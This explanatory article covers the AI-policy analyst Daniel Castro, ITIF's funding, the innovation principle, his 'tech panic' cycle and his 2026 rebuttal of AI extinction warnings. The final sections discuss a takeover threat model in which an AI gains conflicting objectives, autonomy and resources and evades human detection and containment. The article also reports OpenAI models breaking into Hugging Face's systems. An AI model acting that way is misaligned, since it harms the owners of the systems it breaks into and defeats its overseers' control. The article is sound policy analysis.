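# Daniel Castro on AI Risk, Technology Panics and AI Safety

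## Who Daniel Castro is and the principle behind his views

Daniel Castro is an American technology-policy analyst and the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. He argues that public fear of new technologies usually exceeds what the evidence supports, and that lawmakers who act on the fear make bad rules. He has applied this argument to privacy, facial recognition, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence, including to the warning that AI could one day kill everyone. He calls such waves of fear "tech panics" and says they rise and fade in a recognizable cycle.

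An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* gives a common example of how that could go wrong, in which a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible might use up everything people need because nobody gave it a reason to stop. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers use the term for models that could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, as Castro's colleague Michelle Lopes Maldonado explains in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

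### Career and current post

Castro studied foreign service at Georgetown University and information security at Carnegie Mellon. According to his staff biography, ITIF's *Daniel Castro*, he built training simulations at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh and then audited the computer security of federal agencies for the Government Accountability Office. He joined ITIF in 2007, a year after Robert Atkinson founded it. He set up the Center for Data Innovation (the Center) there and rose to vice president.

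ITIF works on subjects from semiconductors and drug development to trade and clean energy, and its stated mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation and raise productivity. The Center for Data Innovation is its arm for data and AI, and it publishes most of what Castro writes on AI. The Center has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, according to its *About the Center*.

ITIF (2025) announced on September 16 of that year that Castro would succeed Atkinson. ITIF (2026) announced that he took over on May 4, 2026, after a unanimous board vote. He most likely still directs the Center as well, though the sources conflict. In March 2026 the Center was still issuing statements from "Director Daniel Castro", including *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (Castro, 2026). The May announcement refers to his directorship in the past tense, but the biography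 on ITIF's site in late November states that he "founded and is director of" the Center. Maldonado, a former Virginia legislator, joined on June 1 as associate director of AI policy, according to ITIF (2026). The staff list in ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* includes Castro, Maldonado and a research assistant, and no other director.

Castro has testified before Congress on AI, privacy and cybersecurity, and in 2015 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker appointed him to her department's Data Advisory Council. In March 2026 he opposed Maryland's Senate Bill 889 in a letter to a state Senate committee, which ITIF lists among its filings. In July he spoke about speeding up the use of AI at an event in a House office building, listed in ITIF's *Capitol Hill Conference on AI, Cyber, & Tech Policy Priorities* (2026). That month he also addressed a Beijing symposium on AI and international security.

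It is less clear how much this changes policy. ITIF lists many results that it says reflect the Center's advocacy, including a 2019 law on open government data and an executive order on AI by President Trump. That wording shows that the policies match the Center's positions, but not that the Center influenced them. ITIF does have access to policymakers, though. Its "About" page carries praise from Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer who was then working at the company Scale AI. By June 2026 Kratsios was running the White House science office, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

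### Who pays for ITIF

ITIF is a nonprofit, and its *Our Supporters* has about sixty entries for gifts above $10,000 in the past fiscal year, one of them anonymous. Most are companies or trade associations. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and SpaceX, along with the big telephone and cable companies and a good part of the drug industry, but not OpenAI. Five foundations appear, and others have given in the past. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2020), for example, records a grant of $100,000 over two years for general operations. The donor list doesn't give the amount of each gift, so it can't show how far ITIF depends on any one company.

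Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* calls ITIF "industry-funded" and quotes Castro's reply to the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month halt in training the largest models. Meyer (2023), in the Fortune newsletter *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, calls the Center "a reliably pro-Big Tech think tank". ITIF's own disclosures confirm that it is industry-funded, while Meyer's description is a passing judgment about the Center's output.

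ITIF responds that it follows an internal code of ethics that includes "editorial independence", and that it looks for information that challenges its views. It also says openly that it believes innovation "is almost always a force for good" and that for-profit businesses, including large ones, should usually compete with relatively few restrictions. It adds that its goals and values determine which issues it takes up and which frameworks it uses to analyze them. A company that wants light regulation therefore doesn't need to pressure ITIF's analysts, because it can fund people who already agree with it. Donors may get what they hoped for even if ITIF's editorial independence is genuine.

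Donor funding doesn't show whether an argument is good, but it is a reason to check the evidence more carefully where donors have a stake, and to look for what an author has left out. For example, Castro's 2019 report on AI regulation defends products of Google, Amazon and Uber by name. All three companies (Google through its parent, Alphabet) are on the current donor list, although that list does not show who gave in 2019.

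The donors also don't all want the same thing. In September 2026 Castro wrote *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* for the Center for Data Innovation, opposing a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier". The head of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had both expressed support for slowing down. So Castro publicly opposed the leaders of three donors or their subsidiaries. This is some evidence that his views are independent of the donors, though not strong evidence, since faster AI development benefits the chipmakers and cloud companies on the same list.

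### Two principles and the burden of proof

Castro and McLaughlin (2019) state the idea behind Castro's writing on AI most fully in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Castro later turned the same outlook into guidance for regulators in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (Castro, 2023).

Castro and Michael McLaughlin define the precautionary principle as the idea that if an innovation may harm the public or the environment, the people proposing it must prove that it will not. The government should limit its use until somebody does. They contrast this with the innovation principle, which holds that most innovations benefit society and carry risks that are "modest and not irreversible", so the government should let them go ahead and build guardrails where necessary. They think market competition, lawsuits, existing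 law and light, targeted rules can usually deal with any remaining problems. The innovation principle still allows regulation. Castro and McLaughlin think it is legitimate to regulate self-driving cars for safety, but they object to restricting them to protect drivers' jobs.

In practice, precaution and the innovation principle differ in who has to prove what. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed in 2017 that a National Algorithms Safety Board should review new algorithms. Under his plan, a bank that wanted to use one to decide on loans would have to satisfy the board before it changed how it lends. Under the innovation principle, the bank could go ahead, subject to the discrimination law that already binds its human loan officers. Anyone who wanted a new rule would have to give reasons to expect that existing forces will not be enough and that the potential harm is more than minor.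 The two approaches may well lead to the same decision when the evidence is good, but evidence about a new technology is usually thin, and in that case the bank could use the algorithm only under the innovation principle.

Castro and McLaughlin give two different standards for when a new rule is justified. Under their definition, a "reasonable expectation" of trouble is enough, which would allow a government to act on a well-founded forecast. In the summary at the start of the report, they say policymakers should wait and craft solutions for specific problems "if they occur". The difference hardly matters for loan algorithms, but it matters greatly for a danger that has not yet occurred anywhere, because only the first standard would let a government act in advance.

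For systems already in use, they propose what they call algorithmic accountability. A regulator asks whether consumers suffered an injury, whether the operator had controls to check that the system worked as intended, and whether the operator put things right. Penalties rise with negligence and the severity of the harm. Liability falls on the operator (the party that deploys the algorithm), not the developer. That makes sense for a bank but works less well when the fault lies in the model itself and thousands of operators have bought the same one.

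An Illinois case shows how a penalty can depend on what counts as an "injury". A mother sued the Six Flags amusement park because it had scanned her son's thumbprint for a season pass without the written consent that state law requires. Castro and McLaughlin see no actual harm and so little or no reason for a penalty. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs need not show actual harm, which exposed the park to damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The court's position is reasonable in one respect. A customer can't replace a stolen thumbprint the way they could a stolen password, so a rule that applies only after a theft would be too late to protect them.

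### The case against precaution

Castro and McLaughlin list ten drawbacks of precautionary policy. They argue that developers pay more and move more slowly, and small firms may never start. Businesses adopt less AI, and what they adopt is worse. Consumers face higher prices and fewer products, the economy grows less, and the country falls behind its rivals, which affects national security. Their underlying point is that a rule against a possible harm also blocks a possible benefit.

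One of their examples is the testing of self-driving cars. New York required companies to test under state police supervision and to pay for the escort, and very little testing took place there. They prefer California's approach, which required a driver behind the wheel in its first rules of 2014 and dropped the requirement in 2018 as the technology improved. The comparison makes New York's rule look foolish, but it is a weaker argument against precaution itself, because the approach they prefer also began with a cautious rule and relaxed it later.

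Castro and McLaughlin also give an example from medicine. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital trained Deep Patient on the health data of 700,000 patients. It predicts a range of diseases, including schizophrenia, which doctors struggle to foresee, but its developers find it difficult to explain particular predictions. A law that allowed only explainable AI would push hospitals toward simpler and less accurate tools. Critics point to DeepMind, which in 2018 produced a system that reads eye scans and shows doctors the features it found. Castro and McLaughlin reply that this took one of the world's leading AI companies nearly two years, and that most firms could not match it. They would instead have operators check a system's accuracy against results. This is a reasonable substitute as long as results arrive soon enough to learn from and mistakes are small enough to survive.

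The weakest part of the case is that it gives weight to forecasts of a technology's benefits but not to forecasts of its harms, a difference that is hard to justify. Castro and McLaughlin write that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits", yet many of the benefits they count are forecasts. They cite an estimate by Intel and a research firm that driverless vehicles could create an economy worth $7 trillion by 2050, and a PricewaterhouseCoopers prediction that AI could raise world output by 14 percent by 2030.

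ITIF (2019) launched the report with the claim that the AI debate was dividing into people who want to enable innovation and people who want to slow or stop it. In Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, other critics call this a false choice. As evidence that precaution and innovation can go together, they cite the European Union's draft AI law, which proposed banning certain practices, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques. In the report, Castro and McLaughlin partly concede the point by accepting minimum safety standards for cars and impact assessments for police use of facial recognition.

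### Harm that nobody can undo

The standard objection to the innovation principle is that waiting for proof of harm works only if someone can repair the harm afterwards. A bank can reverse a refused loan, a court can award damages, and regulators can learn from each failure what to fix. But if a failure kills everyone, or leaves people permanently unable to correct the system that caused it, nobody can apply the lesson. The innovation principle relies mostly on lawsuits and market pressure, which work only if people survive to use them. The objection applies even if the disaster is unlikely, provided that clear proof might come too late to act on.

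Castro and McLaughlin accept that precaution "makes sense" for nuclear power because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic. Their definition of the innovation principle also depends on the risks not being irreversible. The remaining dispute is whether advanced AI is more like nuclear power or delivery robots.

Castro and McLaughlin say little about this. They quote Musk's 2017 statement that AI is "a rare case" in which regulation should come before the trouble and not after it. Musk was asking for the same kind of exception they had just granted to nuclear power. They call his warnings "nonsense" and cite two experts. Max Versace, who runs a robotics company, compared the chance of a scientist building Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, to that of someone accidentally building the space station from Legos. Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher, said that a sentient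 AI with a robot army "has no chance of coming to pass". Neither quotation contains an argument, and both are about the film's scenario rather than the paper-clip machine, which needs no feelings or army. Castro and McLaughlin also offer no test for deciding which technologies deserve the nuclear exception, so readers have no standard for checking the verdict on AI.

They give a better reply elsewhere in the report, which is that delay can also kill people. They cite research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people who died of malnourishment in African nations that delayed approving them. Those deaths were as irreversible as any other loss. This is a strong argument against banning a crop or a car, because a regulator can estimate how many people would die with the ban and without it.

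The argument is weaker when the risk is extinction. Suppose that delaying AI would cause a million deaths through late medicines and avoidable crashes. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. But nobody knows how to measure a change that small, or whether a delay would produce it.

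Castro has since based his argument mainly on this uncertainty. He once dismissed the danger as nonsense, but in his September 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation he writes that there is no empirical basis for putting any number on the risk of extinction, and that potentially catastrophic risks "justify research precisely because uncertainty remains". He wants governments and companies to test for dangerous capabilities and study alignment while development continues at full speed, which still leaves the burden of proof with those who want to slow it.

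## The panic cycle, from privacy in 2015 to generative AI in 2023

Castro also has a historical argument for putting the burden of proof on a technology's critics. He thinks people have panicked about new technologies many times, most of the harms they feared never came, and lawmakers should therefore be slow to act on the next alarm. Castro and Alan McQuinn first set this out in *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), an ITIF report that deals only with privacy. Grady and Castro (2023) applied the same model to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music from a simple prompt, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*.

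The idea is older than either report. Sociologists have studied "moral panics" since the 1970s. Adam Thierer, a researcher at the Mercatus Center and usually an ally of Castro's, described cycles of panic about technology in the Technology Liberation Front's *Techno-Panic Cycles and How the Latest Privacy Scare Fits In* (2011). Castro and McQuinn added a chart with named stages, which they present as the counterpart of the "hype cycle", a chart from the advisory firm Gartner that tracks inflated expectations of a new product.

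### The four stages

The chart shows public fear rising quickly after a technology appears and then declining. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) describes four stages, with a turning point at the end of each of the first three.

During Trusting Beginnings, few people use the technology or know much about it, so fear is low. This stage ends at the Point of Panic, when privacy advocates raise the alarm. Castro and McQuinn call these advocates "privacy fundamentalists", a term they take from the privacy researcher Alan Westin. In the Rising Panic stage, journalists and policymakers repeat the warnings, and fear grows until it peaks at the Height of Hysteria. Deflating Fears begins as people try the technology and discover what it is good for. At the Point of Practicality, most of them stop worrying, and the last stage, Moving On, begins.

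In this model, fear rises with publicity and falls as people use the technology themselves. Castro said in ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015) that people see through marketing hype but are much less skeptical of privacy warnings. He concludes that lawmakers shouldn't rely on opinion polls taken during a panic. In his launch slides, *The Sky is Not Falling* (2015), he gives the example of a Federal Trade Commission staff report that cited a survey in which 87 percent of consumers were concerned about the data that smart devices collect.

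Castro and McQuinn think panics do damage. In its summary of the report, ITIF cites a finding that seven in ten consumers would not use Google Glass, a headset with a camera, because of privacy concerns. ITIF also partly blames privacy advocates for delays to smart electricity meters and electronic identification.

### The Kodak camera and RFID tags

Their oldest example is the Kodak camera, and the blog Empoprise-BI (2015) quotes their account of it at length. George Eastman introduced the camera in 1888 for $25. People no longer had to hold a pose for a minute or more, so a stranger could photograph them before they noticed. The Trusting Beginnings stage lasted a few months at most, because by that summer the *Hartford Courant* was warning readers to "beware the Kodak". As the panic rose, newspapers wrote about the "Kodak fiend", who took unflattering pictures or didn't ask permission.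 President Theodore Roosevelt told a boy who tried to photograph him that he ought to be ashamed of himself.

The fear then faded as more people used cameras. By 1905 Eastman's company had sold 1.2 million cameras and nearly a third of Americans had taken up photography, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. Today most people carry a camera in their pocket and consider it normal.

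But some of the harm was real, and people did not simply get used to it. In 1904 a photographer sold a portrait of Elizabeth Peck, who didn't drink, to a whiskey company that used it in an advertisement with a made-up endorsement. A flour company had earlier put the face of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on advertisements all over her hometown. She sued, but New York's highest court ruled against her in 1902. After a public outcry, the state legislature banned companies from using a person's likeness in advertising or trade without written consent. Courts in nearly every state eventually recognized some claim of this kind, according to Smithsonian magazine.

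This history partly supports Castro and McQuinn. Peck had sat for a studio portrait, so the harm she suffered was not the one the *Courant* had predicted. New York's law still let strangers take snapshots, and people learned to live with those. But they had less reason to worry about advertisers because they had won a law restricting them.

In his slides, Castro counted articles on RFID privacy from 2000 to 2015, in two-year periods. RFID tags are small chips that identify a product by radio. The count measures press attention rather than fear or harm. It could fall because people learned that the tags were harmless, or because companies dropped the plans that people objected to.

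There is some evidence for both explanations. *Spychips*, a well-known book against the tags, gave no concrete example of the tags invading anyone's privacy, according to *Spychips Book Fails to Make Its Case*, a review in the trade publication RFID Journal. But in March 2003 a chipmaker announced that it would ship 15 million tags for Benetton clothes, and a consumer group called for a boycott within days. RFID Journal's *Spychips Revisited* acknowledges that Benetton backed off but insists that the company never meant to track anyone. The debate had changed little in more than five years, according to RFID Journal's *Addressing Fears About RFID* (2008).

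### What the model predicted in 2015

Castro and McQuinn also placed technologies of the time on the curve. They put facial recognition and behavioral advertising near the peak, and drones, wearable devices and internet-connected household goods still climbing toward it, according to Henwood (2015) in *Panic in Privacy City*, a post on the New Zealand privacy commissioner's website.

Facial recognition is a useful test of the panic cycle, because a technology near the cycle's peak in 2015 should have caused less fear within a few years. By 2019 many people were happily unlocking their phones with their faces. But San Francisco barred its own agencies from using the technology that May, and the same year Castro, writing with McLaughlin, accepted impact assessments for police use. The prediction held for phones but not for policing, and a single curve can't show both. Panelists at the report's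 launch had already pointed out that government use calls for more care than private use.

The model did better on wearables and drones, which *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* mentions in passing among the technologies that people came to accept. But Google Glass, also a wearable, disappeared from the market, and the model does not account for products that people keep rejecting.

Castro and his colleagues found more support for the panic cycle in opinion polls. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016), to which Castro contributed, notes that Americans were more comfortable with older technologies, such as workplace cameras, than with newer ones, such as smart thermostats. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 54 percent of people found it acceptable for employers to install cameras against theft, and 24 percent found it unacceptable. In a 2005 survey,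 15 percent had agreed with such monitoring and 43 percent had disagreed. In 2004, 52 percent had worried about how much data supermarkets collected through loyalty cards, while 32 percent in the Pew survey found trading data for savings unacceptable.

ITIF warns that these surveys used different methods. The loyalty-card surveys also asked different questions, and a shopper can worry about the data but still take the discount. ITIF made one testable prediction, that if Pew repeated the survey in a few years, it would find less concern about thermostats and car monitoring.

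### From privacy to creative work

In 2023, Patrick Grady and Castro kept the four stages but took their historical cases from creative work: printed books, recorded sound and film. They argue that each of these, like generative AI, has many uses, introduces new kinds of content and makes content much cheaper to produce.

They date the Point of Panic for books to the early nineteenth century, when faster presses had lowered prices and the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge was complaining about the "multitude of books". At the height of the panic, newspapers blamed novels for suicides, and one reported that an 11-year-old had gone to an asylum for repeating lines from a story. Fear declined as literacy spread and books became cheaper still, and by the early twentieth century critics were left to warn about the dangers of reading in bed.

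The fear of recorded sound was mostly about jobs. The American Federation of Musicians unsuccessfully asked regulators in 1930 to limit how much radio stations played records, and in 1942 it barred its members from recording. By then, records filled 55.9 percent of the music time on the American radio stations in one study. In a poll, 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union. The union ended the ban after a Senate hearing, in return for royalties for its members. Grady and Castro call the fears about jobs unfounded because recordings did not replace live shows. But the survival of live music doesn't show that the musicians of the 1930s kept their jobs, and the royalties suggest that their complaint had some merit.

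The film panic ended with a similar change of mind. In 1916 Britain's home secretary, Herbert Samuel, blamed films for much of the rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, again as home secretary, he told Parliament that cinema probably prevented more crime than it caused. In between, the British censors had gone from two rules to seven, and American studios soon worked under a production code that required films to promote good behavior. These restrictions conflict with the claim in Grady and Castro's introduction that policymakers of the past were unlikely to do much to restrict such technologies. Their own example shows that governments and censors did regulate film, which flourished anyway. They also accept that concerns about age ratings "have merit and remain relevant today".

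Grady and Castro name four forces behind every panic:

- **Elitism:** people with status resent a tool that opens their field to everyone else. Critics looked down on dime novels partly because working-class people read them.
- **Legacy industries:** existing businesses and workers defend their income, as the musicians' union did.
- **Antitech crusaders:** professional critics attract grants and sell books by spreading alarm. (The same suspicion could apply to ITIF, which takes money from technology companies.)
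- **News media:** outlets compete for attention with ever more extreme headlines.

Somebody might exaggerate a danger for these reasons, but the danger could still be real. A musician who stands to lose work to recorded music has a motive to complain, and is also likely to notice the loss first.

Grady and Castro trace the generative AI panic to 2022, when an artist won a prize at a state fair with an AI-generated image. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months. In May 2023, they placed generative AI in the Rising Panic stage, short of the Height of Hysteria. They saw signs of rising panic in Italy's ban on ChatGPT that March, European proposals to treat text generators as high-risk, and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

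The paper draws three lessons. The first, "The Sky Is Not Falling", is that many past fears never came true. The second, "This Time Is Not Different", answers people who say that a new technology is unlike any before it. The paper's example is the technology critic Tristan Harris, who said that nobody was upset when bicycles appeared, although newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane. The third lesson, "Don't Overreact", leads to the main recommendation, which is that policymakers should put off any law or regulation aimed directly at generative AI until the panic reaches its final stage, and then target only actual harms.

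### Has the news become more negative?

Grady and Castro base their claim that the media favor alarm partly on an earlier study by Doug Allen and Castro. According to ITIF (2017), Allen and Castro analyzed 250 articles published between 1986 and 2013 in *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. They found that coverage in the 1980s and early 1990s was mostly favorable and focused on economic and military advantages. After that, more articles dealt with lost jobs, environmental damage and less face-to-face contact. When civil-society groups were quoted, they were critical on average about 46 percent of the time in the 1980s and 1990s and 77 percent of the time in later years.

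Allen and Castro attribute the change to a growing number of advocacy groups and attention-seeking scholars, and to newspapers that had less money for reporting and earned revenue from page views. They argue that technology had not become more dangerous over this period.

The sample is small for such a long period, at about three articles per newspaper per year. A larger problem is that an analysis of newspaper text can't show whether a change in tone was justified. Between 1986 and 2013 computers moved from offices into nearly every part of people's lives, so there was more to both praise and criticize. According to ITIF's summary of the study, positive claims came more often from the private sector, and negative ones more often from civil society and government. The early coverage may therefore have been too trusting, and the later coverage closer to the truth.

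### When a warning prevents the harm

Thierer spoke at the launch of the 2015 report and praised it, but in the Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), he objects that Castro and McQuinn never explain which privacy harms would be serious enough to deserve alarm. He admits that his own work has the same gap. At the launch, Castro advised lawmakers to intervene when there is "clear privacy harm", but this advice doesn't help them recognize a serious danger beforehand.

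Thierer also defended the professionals whom companies hire to manage privacy risks. Castro and McQuinn had accused them of having a financial interest in exaggerating those risks. In Thierer's experience, most of them spend their time solving privacy problems before a panic starts.

Tim Henwood's deeper objection, in his post for the New Zealand commissioner's site, is that a warning can change what companies do, so the feared harm may not appear because people took the warning seriously. His example is a Jeep that security researchers hacked to demonstrate a danger after years of unheeded warnings. RFID tags are another example, since the research center that developed their specifications added a "kill switch" at the suggestion of privacy groups, according to RFID Journal's *Opposition to RFID Tracking Grows*. If few tags were then used to spy on people, that is poor evidence that the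 groups' fears were unfounded.

Castro accepts part of this. At the 2015 launch he said privacy critics have an important role in identifying harm to consumers, and he encouraged them to work with companies. But he also wanted them to focus on harms that had already occurred, and a kill switch is most useful before any harm occurs. In 2023 Grady and Castro conceded more, writing that the failure of past fears to come true "does not mean there were no risks in the first place", because society and markets often adapted to reduce those risks.

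That is a large concession, because if people adapted in response to warnings, then some of the warnings in past panics were useful. To show that the warnings were exaggerated, Castro would have to compare technologies that drew warnings with similar ones that did not, and neither report makes this comparison.

### Choosing the cases and telling the stage

The main historical cases in the two reports are photography, the transistor, RFID tags, printed books, recorded sound and film. People came to accept all six technologies. These cases show that some panics fade, but not how often, because a fair sample would also include alarms that turned out to be right. In the 1920s, public-health scientists correctly warned that lead in gasoline would poison people, but companies sold leaded gasoline for decades anyway. Castro could fairly reply that he was writing about information and creative tools,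 not chemicals. That reply would also limit how far his lessons apply to a technology whose dangers may be of a different kind.

His claim that familiarity reduces fear has better evidence behind it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology worry less about its effect on the young. Familiarity can reduce a fear whether or not it was justified, and the paper cautions that its finding shouldn't necessarily settle fears about any particular technology.

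The stages are also hard to identify until the outcome is known. In Grady and Castro's account, the Trusting Beginnings stage lasted more than 300 years for printed books but only a few months for the Kodak. The harshest attack they quote on recorded sound is from 1878, when *The New York Times* suggested (perhaps not seriously) that somebody ought to hang Thomas Edison, yet they date the Point of Panic decades later. A lawmaker in 2023 therefore had no reliable way to know whether fear of AI was near its peak, or whether it would ever fall.

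The psychologist Amy Orben explains the same pattern differently. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with a pediatrician who claimed in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Parents and researchers later asked nearly the same questions about television, video games and social media. Orben's cycle also has four stages. Society starts to worry about a technology, and politicians gain attention from the worry but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they start over. Before they have useful results, a newer technology arrives and everyone turns to that.

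Orben agrees with Castro that many old fears look silly now, and she describes the precautionary principle as a "very extreme and laborsome solution" that could block useful progress. But in her account, evidence never settles the concern, and fear fades because the public moves on to the next technology. The decline in fear that Castro takes as proof of a false alarm may therefore show only that people have started worrying about something else.

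Orben's article also contains the strongest argument against Castro's advice to wait. She draws on David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that a technology's harms often become clear only after society has come to depend on it, when control is slow, difficult and expensive. In Castro's model, society has already integrated the technology by the time the last stage begins. If Collingridge is right, Grady and Castro are advising lawmakers to wait until mistakes are hardest to fix. Orben concludes that technology policy will always be something of a gamble, because good evidence arrives too late. Some of those gambles carry little risk, though. The RFID developers added their kill switch early, without waiting for proof of harm, and it didn't stop anyone from selling the tags.

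## Why Castro rejects extinction warnings and calls to pause

On March 29, 2023, Castro issued a statement against the open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months. He wrote that the critics had no evidence that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, posed an existential risk. He added that a pause would let China gain an advantage. For most people, he argued, the real danger was getting AI too late and losing chances to improve health care, address climate change and prevent accidents at work and on the roads.

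These claims don't depend on each other. Someone can believe that AI could kill everyone and also that a pause would help China, or think the danger is imaginary but doubt that a six-month pause would lead to many deaths.

Castro was largely right about the models of the time, and two advocates of far greater caution agree. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) told senators that that year's systems posed no existential threat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting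 on bacteria.

But the letter was about systems stronger than GPT-4, so the harmlessness of GPT-4 couldn't settle the matter.

### The warnings of September 2026

Castro made his fullest argument in his article for the Center for Data Innovation on September 16, 2026. Earlier that month, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Their colleague Samuel Marks said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic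 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Castro was also answering Amodei, who wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly but does not propose to halt training. Under Amodei's plan, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would check that they had. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators. Amodei then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian states as far as they can.

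Castro replies that these warnings are not new, except for Hubinger's 10 percent figure. Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014.

He is wrong about that figure. According to Nolan, the typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Castro also misses what was new in Amodei's essay, that Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. Amodei says he did so because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

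### Putting a number on extinction

Castro rejects any numerical estimate of the risk of extinction from AI because no AI has ever become an autonomous, self-improving agent with its own goal of eliminating humans. Researchers therefore have no record for calculating how often this happens, and no model that converts today's capabilities into a probability.

Castro is right that the published figures are not measurements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99 percent, Musk around 20 percent, and Amodei 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers every number a wild guess but thinks the danger is much smaller than that of nuclear war. Some of these people mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Estimates that differ this much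 and refer to different events don't come from shared data.

But a lack of data doesn't support a low estimate any more than a high one. Castro doesn't offer a low number, yet his advice to keep going at full speed makes sense only if the risk is small or if slowing down wouldn't reduce it. In a September 3 statement from ITIF (2026), he opposed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, partly because "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". The same uncertainty applies to continuing at full speed.

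People also estimate the chances of events that have never happened. Freitas Groff (2023) collects groups of events that an AI takeover might resemble and starts from how often they led to disaster, but warns readers not to treat the result as final. The estimate depends heavily on which events are comparable.

Surveys can at least show who is worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That makes it hard to dismiss the warnings as marketing, but it remains a poll of opinions. Castro could also point to "superforecasters", people who forecast professionally, who are more optimistic than AI experts according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*

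### The chain of five conditions

Castro next argues that extinction depends on a long chain of assumptions. In his account, all of the following must happen:

1. An AI system becomes vastly more capable.
2. It acquires or develops objectives that conflict with human interests.
3. It gains enough autonomy and access to resources.
4. People fail to detect or contain what it does.
5. It overcomes the technical, institutional or physical constraints that remain.

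He accepts that researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain in controlled settings, but sees little evidence that the whole chain will occur in the real world.

A chain like this sounds unlikely because probabilities shrink when multiplied. Castro assigns no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrations. If each condition has a 50 percent chance, all five come true about 3 percent of the time. At about 63 percent each, the result is Hubinger's 10 percent, and at 90 percent each, it is about 59 percent. The number of steps therefore can't settle the dispute, because moderate changes in these chances lead from Castro's view to Hubinger's and well past it.

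The multiplication is also valid only if each number is the chance of meeting a condition given that the earlier ones have been met. Suppose someone gives every condition 50 percent when considering it alone. A vastly more capable system would be better at getting resources, hiding its actions and working around obstacles, so the last three conditions might rise to 90 percent once the first is met. The total is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 18 percent, about six times the original answer. The conditions can also influence each other in Castro's favor. If an AI misbehaves clumsily early on, people may tighten their controls and make the fourth condition less likely.

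There may also be more than one chance for things to go wrong. If ten systems each had an independent 3 percent chance of completing the chain, there would be about a 26 percent chance that at least one would do so.

Bourgon in effect believes the first condition makes the others very likely. He expects AI to pass human ability at most mental tasks, as it did at chess, and to keep improving. Developers "grow" these systems by training them rather than designing them piece by piece, and nobody really understands why they do what they do. After more than a decade of work on alignment, MIRI considers the problem nowhere near solved. Bourgon concludes that if developers build smarter-than-human AI with anything like current understanding, people will lose control of it and most likely go extinct.

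He also points out that humans have driven many species to extinction without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. Castro observes that no AI has had a goal of eliminating humans, but his own second condition requires only objectives that conflict with human interests, which is much easier to satisfy.

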